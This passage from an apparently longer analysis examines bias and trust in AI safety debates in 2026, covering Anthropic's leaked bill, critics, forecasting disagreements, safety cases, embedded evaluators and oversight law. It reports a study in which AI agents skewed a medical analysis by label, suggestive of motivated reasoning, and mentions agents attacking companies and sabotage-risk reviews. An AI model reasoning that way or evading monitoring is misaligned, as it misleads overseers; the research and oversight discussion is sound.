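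Some critics don't fit the table. The AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, who says that Anthropic has always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to harm from today's chatbots. She never accepted the company's reputation for safety, so her criticism doesn't break an earlier alliance.

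AI companies aren't a single bloc either. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic was the only frontier developer that had declined to sign an open letter led by Nvidia's chief executive about open models.

The careful builders and the halt advocates share the most members. Several former employees told Nolan that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought its leaders weren't serious or trustworthy enough about safety. Most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community. People still move between the two groups. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains at length why he left a major funder of AI safety work to help design Claude's character.

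The connection can also embarrass people. A 2025 forum post, *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, complains that the company played down its ties to effective altruism, probably because the movement had a bad reputation in some circles. The writer saw this evasiveness as a reason to trust Anthropic less when more was at stake.

### Anthropic's break with its old allies

Anthropic had already upset many safety advocates by removing its promise to pause. Then, in October 2026, somebody leaked a draft AI safety bill that the company had shared with a few congressional offices. Advocates said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and one described being "viscerally angry", according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The main complaint was that the bill would override state laws. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*,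 Mowshowitz (2026) thought it overrode so many that it wasn't clearly better than passing nothing.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft translated earlier proposals into legal language and left out some things the company wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas on pacing were too new. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) answered that anyone who circulates a bill is telling legislators what they are asking for. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for regulation, asked why anyone should trust the company. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026) reports that Amodei defended the company's "race to the top".

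On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also say the company uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and has lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

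The non-profit Center for AI Safety announced that it had "joined a rare coalition" by signing (Center for AI Safety, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026). In its newsletter, the center said more plainly that it had led the effort, which had more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #86*, 2026). Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, was an adviser to xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors, when xAI launched in 2023. His role there and Anthropic's revenue are reasons to check both the charges and Anthropic's replies.

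Some of the charges are better supported than others. Anthropic did drop its promise to pause, but it published its reasons, so it is unfair to say it did so "quietly". It does hope to use AI to improve AI, and it warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The charge that it is "racing" is disputed, since Amodei says that was never the plan. The leaked bill gives some support to the charge about lobbying.

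The signers were an unusual mix. They included the president of MIRI and the founder of PauseAI, but also Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible. Nobel laureates, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, a co-founder of xAI and a co-founder of Hugging Face signed too. Hendrycks told Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, that the signers disagree on almost everything but all fear a company that has persuaded itself that everyone benefits if it dominates.

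People who cared only about their own camp would not have signed the statement with their opponents. But people agree more easily on whom to oppose than on what to do. "Self-serving regulation" can mean rules too weak to restrain Anthropic or so strict that they shut out its smaller competitors, so a halt advocate and an accelerationist could both accept the phrase. The signers didn't ask Anthropic to do anything specific, and they would probably have disagreed about what to ask for.

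Anthropic's spokesperson told Nolan in general terms that the company wants to show it is possible "to build AI carefully and succeed commercially". Amodei replied in more detail in December, in a post that 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) published in Chinese. He admitted that Anthropic shouldn't have presented the draft as a complete bill, and that the part overriding state laws was too broad. He rejected his critic's account of the company's past, but thanked the critic for working on AI regulation and said he believed they had the same goals.

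### Facts, strategy and trust

Cautious developers and people who want to halt AI development agree on more of the facts than their dispute suggests. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Hubinger as putting the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Hubinger added that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. On these questions, his views are much closer to PauseAI's than to Newport's.

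Numbers like his are unreliable, however. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe. The typical answer was 10% when the question was specifically about this happening because people lost control of AI. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the second figure shouldn't be higher than the first.

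People who accept Hubinger's estimate can still disagree about strategy. Some may use the replacement argument to say that Anthropic should stay in front, while others may think it should stop. Their disagreement depends on how rivals would respond, which outsiders can partly observe.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic "is the most likely company to get everyone killed". They could think this even if they considered Anthropic more careful than its rivals, because the risk also depends on how likely each company is to build a dangerous system first. Suppose Anthropic has a 50% chance of being first to build a system that could cause a catastrophe, and a 10% chance of losing control of it if it does. Suppose a reckless rival has a 10% chance of being first and a 30% chance of then losing control. The risk is 5% from Anthropic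 and 3% from the rival, even though the rival would be three times as likely to lose control of a system it built.

Much of the anger in late 2026 was about trust. In September, Amodei and Altman both called for AI development to slow down, which brought them closer to what halt advocates wanted (NPR, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*, 2026). The quarrel with Anthropic then got worse, though it should have eased if policy had been the main problem. Either tribal feeling or the leaked bill could explain this. The bill gave advocates a specific reason to doubt that Anthropic would lobby for the policies its chief executive supported in writing.

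In his December post, Amodei accepts that he and his critic may disagree about how to implement particular measures and about the measures' political prospects, but he insists that Anthropic will support those he proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He also says that federal law should mainly set a minimum for the states. Legislators will vote on bills containing measures like these, so outsiders can check whether Anthropic backs them.

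### Does the evidence fit the definition?

Some people clearly do judge a claim by who makes it. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) attacks METR, the non-profit that reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, partly because its chief executive has supported open borders. A person's views on immigration have no bearing on whether they measured an AI model correctly. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei warned against "doomerism", meaning quasi-religious thinking about AI risk. Some people do think that way, but the label also makes it easier to dismiss a high estimate of the risk without examining the reasons for it.

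The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, has been more even-handed. In July, its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) graded nine developers. Anthropic came first overall and in five of the six categories, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. Anthropic's grade was only a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Four months later the institute's chair and president signed the statement calling Anthropic unsafe. The two judgements are compatible, because a company can be the safest of nine and still not be safe enough. If the institute had been treating Anthropic as an enemy, it would hardly have ranked the company first just before the company sold shares.

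It is harder to tell whether people give something up to favour their own side. The closest parallel to Tajfel's boys would be an advocate who opposed a useful law because Anthropic would also gain from it. The objections to the leaked bill don't show this, because they were about the bill's contents.

Zarkesh (2026), a former Anthropic employee, describes something similar inside the company in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*. Zarkesh still believes that Anthropic attracts altruistic people and that Amodei cares deeply about the world. But if you think your company will do more good than its competitors, keeping it ahead starts to look like altruism, and it becomes easier to compromise on safety to keep that lead. Zarkesh recalls that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do research on making models more capable at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without advancing it,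 and later came to see advancing it as desirable.

In the roughly three months between resigning and writing the letter, Zarkesh had hundreds of conversations with people at other companies, in AI safety and in the media. These strengthened the doubts that had led to the resignation. Perhaps outsiders supplied facts that insiders don't hear, or perhaps Zarkesh had started talking mostly to people who shared those doubts. Anthropic's staff could find out which by having similar conversations while they still work there.

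One sign of tribal behaviour is punishing members who agree with the other side. Hubinger kept his job after publicly backing a colleague who had just resigned in protest. OpenAI dismissed two researchers. They say it was because of their contact with outside safety organisations, but the company gives a different reason.

### Twenty-two people try to settle it

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who disagreed about the risks of AI to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The eleven participants who were worried about AI were all specialists in the subject. Of the eleven sceptics, nine were superforecasters and two were specialists. For eight weeks the participants read one another's arguments, discussed them, and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds.

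| Median estimate | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.1% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Powerful AI exists by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The worried group's final estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. With only eleven people on each side, one or two changes of mind can move a median, so the small shift from start to end means little.

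The gap survived weeks of discussion, so misunderstanding didn't explain much of it. The two sides made fairly similar forecasts for the next few years, and both expected powerful AI this century. They differed more about what would happen afterwards and about who had to prove their case. The sceptics thought extinction was an extraordinary claim that needed strong evidence, and expected change to come slowly enough for people to respond. The worried group thought that creating something more capable than humans was dangerous unless somebody showed otherwise.

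One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the twenty-point gap by only about one percentage point.

Such a stubborn gap can arise without tribalism, though it may look tribal. Suppose both sides see a piece of evidence that is ten times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it isn't, and both weigh it perfectly. A sceptic's estimate of the chance of catastrophe rises from 0.12% to about 1.2%, and a worried person's rises from 20% to about 71%. Both have reacted to the evidence in the same way, but the gap between them has grown from about 20 percentage points to about 70.

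All this happened before AI agents started breaking into real companies. The sceptics were mostly superforecasters, a group that had underestimated the speed of AI progress in an earlier tournament. But they already gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, so fast progress alone gives them little reason to expect a catastrophe. Asking the same 22 people again would show whether the events of 2026 have changed their minds.

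### What camps are good for

Camps can also help people find the truth. The philosopher Kevin Zollman (2010) modelled scientists who choose between two methods and share their results. If they all see every result immediately, a run of unlucky results can make them all abandon the better method, and nobody is left to discover the mistake. His example was the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Most researchers gave it up after a large study in 1954 failed to find bacteria in the stomach, and the idea took about thirty years to recover.

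Suppose a research method works 60% of the time, and scientists drop it if it fails in most of its first five trials. The chance that they drop it is 32%. If three separate camps each run their own five trials, the chance that all three drop it is about 3%.

In Zollman's model, a field does better if its members share less information or if they are stubborn, but worse if both are true, because then they never agree, even when the evidence is clear. Sarita Rosenstock and colleagues later found that limiting communication helps only in a narrow range of cases, mainly when the question is hard and the group is small. How to handle the AI transition is certainly a hard question, but there may not be thirty years to correct a mistake.

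MIRI argued for an unpopular view for two decades before governments would listen. Outside critics can also change what a company does, as when Anthropic agreed to revise its bill. But people who are willing to criticise a powerful organisation in public tend to be more combative and suspicious than average. Honest and dishonest companies can both use this to dismiss the criticism, so outsiders learn less from the argument than they should.

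A camp with good intentions can also do harm on a large scale. Richard Ngo's *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (2025) divides the history of AI safety into three periods. Until about 2013, people worked out the main ideas. They then founded organisations and looked for a few huge successes, since a failed start-up does little damage. Now they influence governments and whole industries, and Ngo argues that having a big effect is no longer enough, because it could be a bad one.

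Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, treats the environmental movement as a warning for AI safety. He says that it helped to cause climate change by blocking nuclear power, and slowed clean energy through the laws it got passed. He tells his audience to take such claims at about 80% of their stated strength. Even then, the claim about nuclear power may be too strong, since high building costs also held it back. He also admits that environmentalists steered a lot of money towards solar power. He thinks AI safety could go wrong in similar ways, by speeding up AI, concentrating control over it, or producing regulation that gets in the way of safety work.

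Ngo wants people in AI safety to study politics and history more seriously, and to write up their failures so that others can learn from them. He doesn't think the answer is to make everyone feel guilty or expel people who might lead the movement astray. Politics has few clear rules to break, so he puts more weight on character, and on doing "the right things for the right reasons", because this makes outsiders willing to work with the group.

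## What can correct bias inside an AI organisation?

Good character doesn't protect people from motivated reasoning, because they usually believe they are being fair. Warning them about the bias also does little, according to experiments with negotiators. The more promising remedies change what people have to do, or who checks their work.

### Pre-mortems, scored forecasts and critics

Before carrying out a plan, a team can hold a pre-mortem, in which everyone imagines that the plan has already failed badly and writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein devised the method to make doubts easier to voice. People can point out weaknesses without seeming disloyal, because finding them is the purpose of the exercise.

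In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 people to assess a plan for handling a flu epidemic. A pre-mortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than listing its pros and cons did. Lower confidence is an improvement only if they were overconfident, and the experiment couldn't test whether the plan would have worked. A 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington measured the number and kinds of reasons people gave for an outcome, not whether the reasons were right. It therefore doesn't support the claim business writers often cite it for, that pre-mortems make people 30% better at finding the causes of a future failure.

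Barkett and colleagues recommend a pre-mortem before every deployment, because writing out the decisions that could lead to disaster forces a company to admit how much risk it is accepting. But a team can list the ways a release could go wrong and then release the model anyway. The exercise is more useful if someone has to test for each listed failure and can delay the release until the tests are done.

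Recorded forecasts work against a different habit, which is misremembering what you used to think. People write down probabilities in advance and later calculate a Brier score, the average of

(forecast − result)²

where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a manager gives every release a 2% chance of causing a serious incident within a month, and an engineer gives every release 15%. After 20 releases, three have caused one. The manager scores 0.144 and the engineer 0.128. The scores are close, but if 2% had been right, there would have been less than a 1% chance of three or more incidents, so the manager's optimism is now hard to defend.

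Practice and training can improve such scores. In a forecasting tournament that American intelligence agencies funded from 2011, Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and colleagues gave some volunteers about an hour of training in methods such as starting from base rates. In each of four years, the trained volunteers scored 6% to 11% better than untrained ones. Their questions would soon have answers, and they held no shares whose value depended on those answers. Although an AI company can't score its forecasts of human extinction, it can score forecasts of smaller events, such as whether outside testers will get past a new safeguard within a month.

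An appointed critic, or devil's advocate, is meant to reduce the pressure to agree. Even one dissenter can do this. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants compared the lengths of lines after hearing a group of actors unanimously give wrong answers. The participants went along with the group about 37% of the time. When one actor gave the right answer, they made only a quarter as many mistakes.

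A dissenter can improve a group's decision even when the dissenter is wrong. In 2006 Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked 135 groups of three to choose between four job candidates. Each member had only part of the information, and a group could identify the best candidate only by combining the parts. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong favourite hardly ever succeeded. Groups that disagreed at first did better, even if nobody initially favoured the best candidate.

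In both experiments, the disagreement seemed real to the people taking part. In 2001 Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared people who really held a minority view with people who had agreed to play devil's advocate. Real dissent led others to think of more original ideas, while devil's advocates tended to make them think of more reasons for what they already believed. People can easily discount a critic who is only doing a job, and a group that has appointed one may feel that it has been thorough.

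A company should therefore look for someone who really disagrees, and protect them. Finding one may be difficult if the company's hiring has kept such people out.

### Making the argument for safety explicit

A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a main claim, such as "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". The argument divides that claim into smaller ones that together imply it, and evidence such as test results supports each of the smallest claims.

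Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examine a case in which the developer claims that it could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. That depends on three smaller claims, including that monitoring would detect any such attack within a day, and that the company would switch off the model within a day of learning that it was unsafe. For illustration, they give the three claims probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%. If the claims are independent and nothing else can go wrong, the chance that all three are true is

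0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 43%

A manager who heard the three claims one at a time might find each fairly convincing and never notice that at least one of them was probably false.

A developer that writes its own safety case is trying to show that its model is safe rather than find out whether it is. Barrett and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and compare the developer to a defence lawyer. For instance, a developer that hopes to show that a model can't hack may test it on an unusually hard task and record its failure as evidence of safety, although the model might have managed an easier task that was still dangerous.

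Their solution is to give other people the job of finding "defeaters", doubts that would undermine some part of the argument:

1. The company forms a team with varied backgrounds, which writes the case and attacks it, using pre-mortems and checklists.
2. Experts elsewhere in the company, who had no part in writing it, look for further defeaters.
3. Outsiders such as testing organisations or government agencies do the same.

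After each round, the team repairs the argument or records the doubt as unresolved. The evidence that this works comes mostly from practitioners. For example, outside reviewers of a missile defence system discovered that it could launch by accident. One person involved thought they found the problem partly because they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

Barrett and colleagues expect the critics' biases to cancel out the developers', or at least to correct them substantially. That works only if the biases are similarly strong. If enthusiasm raises the developers' estimate of safety by 20 points and suspicion lowers the critics' estimate by five, the average is still 7.5 points too high. Also, the person who weighs the two sides in an AI company is usually an executive who owns shares, unlike a judge in court, who has no stake in the verdict.

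Even a good process may not produce enough confidence. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a safety case with seven parts, all of which had to be true, and found that 95% confidence in the conclusion required 99.3% confidence in each part. Independent lines of evidence for the same claim could make this easier. If two independent tests each have a 20% chance of missing a danger, both will miss it only 4% of the time. But no test can make anyone 99.3% sure that executives would switch off a profitable model within a day.

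### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators can help with biases that everyone at a company shares, provided the evaluators don't share them. They also need to know enough to judge. METR had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust when it assessed the company's argument that its models were very unlikely to commit dangerous sabotage (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025).

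In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and study both its finished models and how it trained them. Korbak and colleagues say Altman promised similar access on 12 September. They urged OpenAI not to use their dismissal as an excuse to back out.

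Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun work. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can demand redactions in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

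Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. METR is funded by donations, though AI companies have given it free use of their models. Anthropic's other main evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, falls further short of this standard. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Anthropic conceded that pooled or government money would be better, but said neither was available yet.

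There is good evidence that it matters who pays auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) ran an experiment with 473 factories. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the source of the money mattered by itself. Repeating measurements also works less well for AI risk than for pollution, because there is no agreed way to measure AI risk.

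An evaluator can also depend on a company for access. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it needs good working relationships with AI companies, and that this affected its work. It offered participants a "silent exit option", challenged relatively few redactions, and sometimes held back an unflattering claim. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, adds that some METR staff have friends at AI companies and that METR shares a building with some of those companies' employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

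METR has criticised Anthropic despite these ties. In May it found that one of Anthropic's conclusions lacked adequate support, and it challenged the company again in the autumn. Gyges's stronger objection is that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. An evaluator like this is very useful to a company that wants to know the truth, but a company that doesn't can end the arrangement when it becomes inconvenient.

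Using evaluators with different weaknesses may help. METR's ties to Anthropic are mainly social and Accenture's are commercial, so they may not make the same mistakes. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some critics distrust evaluators for their links to effective altruism, a criticism that applies less to Accenture. Anthropic is also talking to Hugging Face, which has first-hand experience of an attack by another developer's agents.

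Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature. Accountants can check a company's books because they agree on what the books should contain, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Until somebody does, evaluators will have to use their own judgement, so they should publish enough evidence for others to challenge their conclusions.

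### What Boeing's inspectors could not do

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX is a less reassuring comparison. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). They had excellent access and knew the aircraft well, but Boeing paid them and decided their promotions.

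A congressional committee that investigated the crashes, which killed 346 people, described a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees. Of those who replied, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Independence from Boeing wouldn't have been enough, because FAA managers also overruled some of the agency's own engineers. Barkett and colleagues think that decades of mostly successful cooperation had led the regulator to trust Boeing instead of checking its work.

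| Evaluator | Employer | Who pays | Formal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing staff acting for the FAA | Boeing | Boeing | Could withhold certification on the FAA's behalf |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Accenture | Anthropic | None |
| METR at Anthropic | METR | Donors | None, but it can publish |
| Bank supervisors | A public regulator | Often compulsory fees on banks | Can order changes, but keep most findings confidential |

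METR is more independent than Boeing's inspectors were, but it can't stop a company from releasing a model. Bank supervisors can order a bank to change, but even they don't always act in time. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors.

The FAA relied on Boeing partly because Boeing's engineers understood the aircraft best, and AI regulators have the same problem. Barkett and colleagues argue that people learn to evaluate frontier models mainly by building them, so the gap between developers' expertise and everyone else's keeps growing. They want evaluators who don't depend on developers for access or funding, and who publish their findings in full, as American air accident investigators do.

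### Safety staff, boards and laws

Safety staff find it easier to object if their promotions don't depend on the managers who want to launch. Barkett and colleagues recommend a separate chain of command for them, with the power to delay a release. Managers would also have to answer safety objections in writing, so that a concern couldn't be dropped unnoticed before it reached senior leaders.

A safety team with its own chain of command still isn't independent if the product team controls its budget. NASA created a new safety office after the Challenger disaster, but the board that investigated the loss of Columbia found that the shuttle programme still paid for much of the safety work, so the safety staff weren't truly independent. Evidence from banks is more encouraging. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) found that large American banks with more powerful risk officers before the 2008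 financial crisis were less exposed to extreme losses during it. But this may be because cautious banks were more likely both to appoint powerful risk officers and to avoid dangerous loans.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and OpenAI's controlling foundation are meant to reduce financial bias at the top of each company. Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors and most of the company's directors. Under OpenAI's 2025 settlement with the attorneys general, a safety committee of the foundation can order the company to hold back a model. Trustees and directors learn about a model mainly from the people who built it, which weakens both arrangements. They would be better informed if outside evaluators reported to them directly.

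Formal power can also fail in practice. OpenAI's old board had the authority to dismiss Altman in 2023, but it couldn't sustain the decision once most of the staff threatened to leave. If trustees or the safety committee blocked a profitable decision and the company obeyed, that would be much better evidence than any charter that they can constrain the company.

Laws can protect employees whatever their company's rules are. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A company can't punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and regularly tell their directors what staff have reported, so that warnings don't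 have to pass through several layers of managers to reach the directors.

That protection doesn't cover engineers who only train models, as Jacob Coxon did, or disclosures to an outside evaluator such as METR. California's general employment law protects a wider group, but mainly when they report that somebody has broken the law. The general laws in New York and Illinois go further by also protecting workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

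Audits are newer. California requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, but not to be audited. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires published safety frameworks and quick reports of serious incidents. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). If developers can choose and pay their auditors, the experiment in Gujarat suggests that many audit reports will be too favourable.

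### Can AI give unbiased advice?

An AI adviser might seem a good way to avoid human bias, because it has no shares to lose and no manager to please. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (Yang, 2026) tested whether AI agents analyse the same numbers differently when only the labels change. The study used four models and 1,800 runs in total, on questions about medicine, elections and war.

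In the medical task, each agent received 20,000 invented health records and had to decide whether an exposure caused throat cancer. Some agents read that the exposure was alcohol, others that it was a Covid vaccine or an unnamed "exposure X". The numbers were identical, and a correct analysis showed that the exposure was harmful. An agent could make the harm seem smaller by mistakenly adjusting for medical visits and medicines that came after the exposure.

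The model GLM-5.2 found harm every time the label was alcohol but only 12% of the time when it was a vaccine. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the mistaken method as its final answer in 6% of the alcohol runs and 66% of the vaccine runs. After finding the correct result, it ran an average of about 4.5 more commands in the vaccine runs, compared with 1.1 in the alcohol runs.

This needn't be motivated reasoning, because the agents had earlier rated alcohol a much more likely cause of cancer than vaccines, and it is reasonable to demand more evidence for a surprising conclusion. Yang then created new data in which the exposure was harmless but the same mistaken method made it look harmful. If the agents had simply thought that vaccines and alcohol required different methods, the same difference should have appeared in the new data. Instead, GLM-5.2 chose the mistaken method in 20% of the alcohol runs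 and none of the vaccine runs. Some agents seemed to prefer whichever method gave the answer they expected. Yang calls this suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning, though the evidence was weaker in the tasks about elections and war.

GPT-5.6 Sol did better, never choosing the mistaken method in the medical task, though the labels still affected its answers about elections. Clearer instructions also helped GLM-5.2. The gap between its alcohol and vaccine answers fell from 88 percentage points to 54 when Yang told it which effect to estimate and which measurements came after the exposure.

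The study didn't test whether a model favours the company that made it. An AI company could find out by giving an adviser the same safety results, attributed sometimes to its own model and sometimes to a rival's. It could also remove the names before asking for an opinion.

Asking many copies of a model doesn't solve the problem of bias, because the copies probably share the same biases. Barrett and colleagues built a panel of 50 simulated experts from a single OpenAI model, giving each a role such as economist or futurist. On 100 questions about world events, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of a human forecasting site. The panel estimated a 67% chance that developers' incentives would discourage them from shutting down a dangerous model. Repeated runs gave similar answers, which shows that the panel is consistent but not that it is unbiased.

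### What better judgement can't fix

In the earlier example, five developers each had a 20% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous step safe, which gave a 67% chance that at least one would go ahead. If one of the five adopts every remedy in this section and never makes that mistake, the chance falls only to 59%.

A company can also judge the danger correctly and carry on, because it expects a less careful rival to take its place if it stops. Pre-mortems and safety cases can't correct that decision, because it may not come from a mistake. Amodei accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real", though he thinks a careful leader can counteract it.

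Rules that bind every developer would put careful developers at less of a disadvantage. Amodei and Mowshowitz both think that companies that comply with such rules should still be liable for carelessness, but that liability alone isn't enough. A company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less as the possible damage grows.

Embedded evaluators might help with competition as well as bias. If every leading developer had them, each could learn whether its rivals were keeping a promise to slow down. Amodei gives this as a main reason for the proposal. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. But the pledge doesn't commit them to slow down, and evaluators can check only the promises that companies have made.
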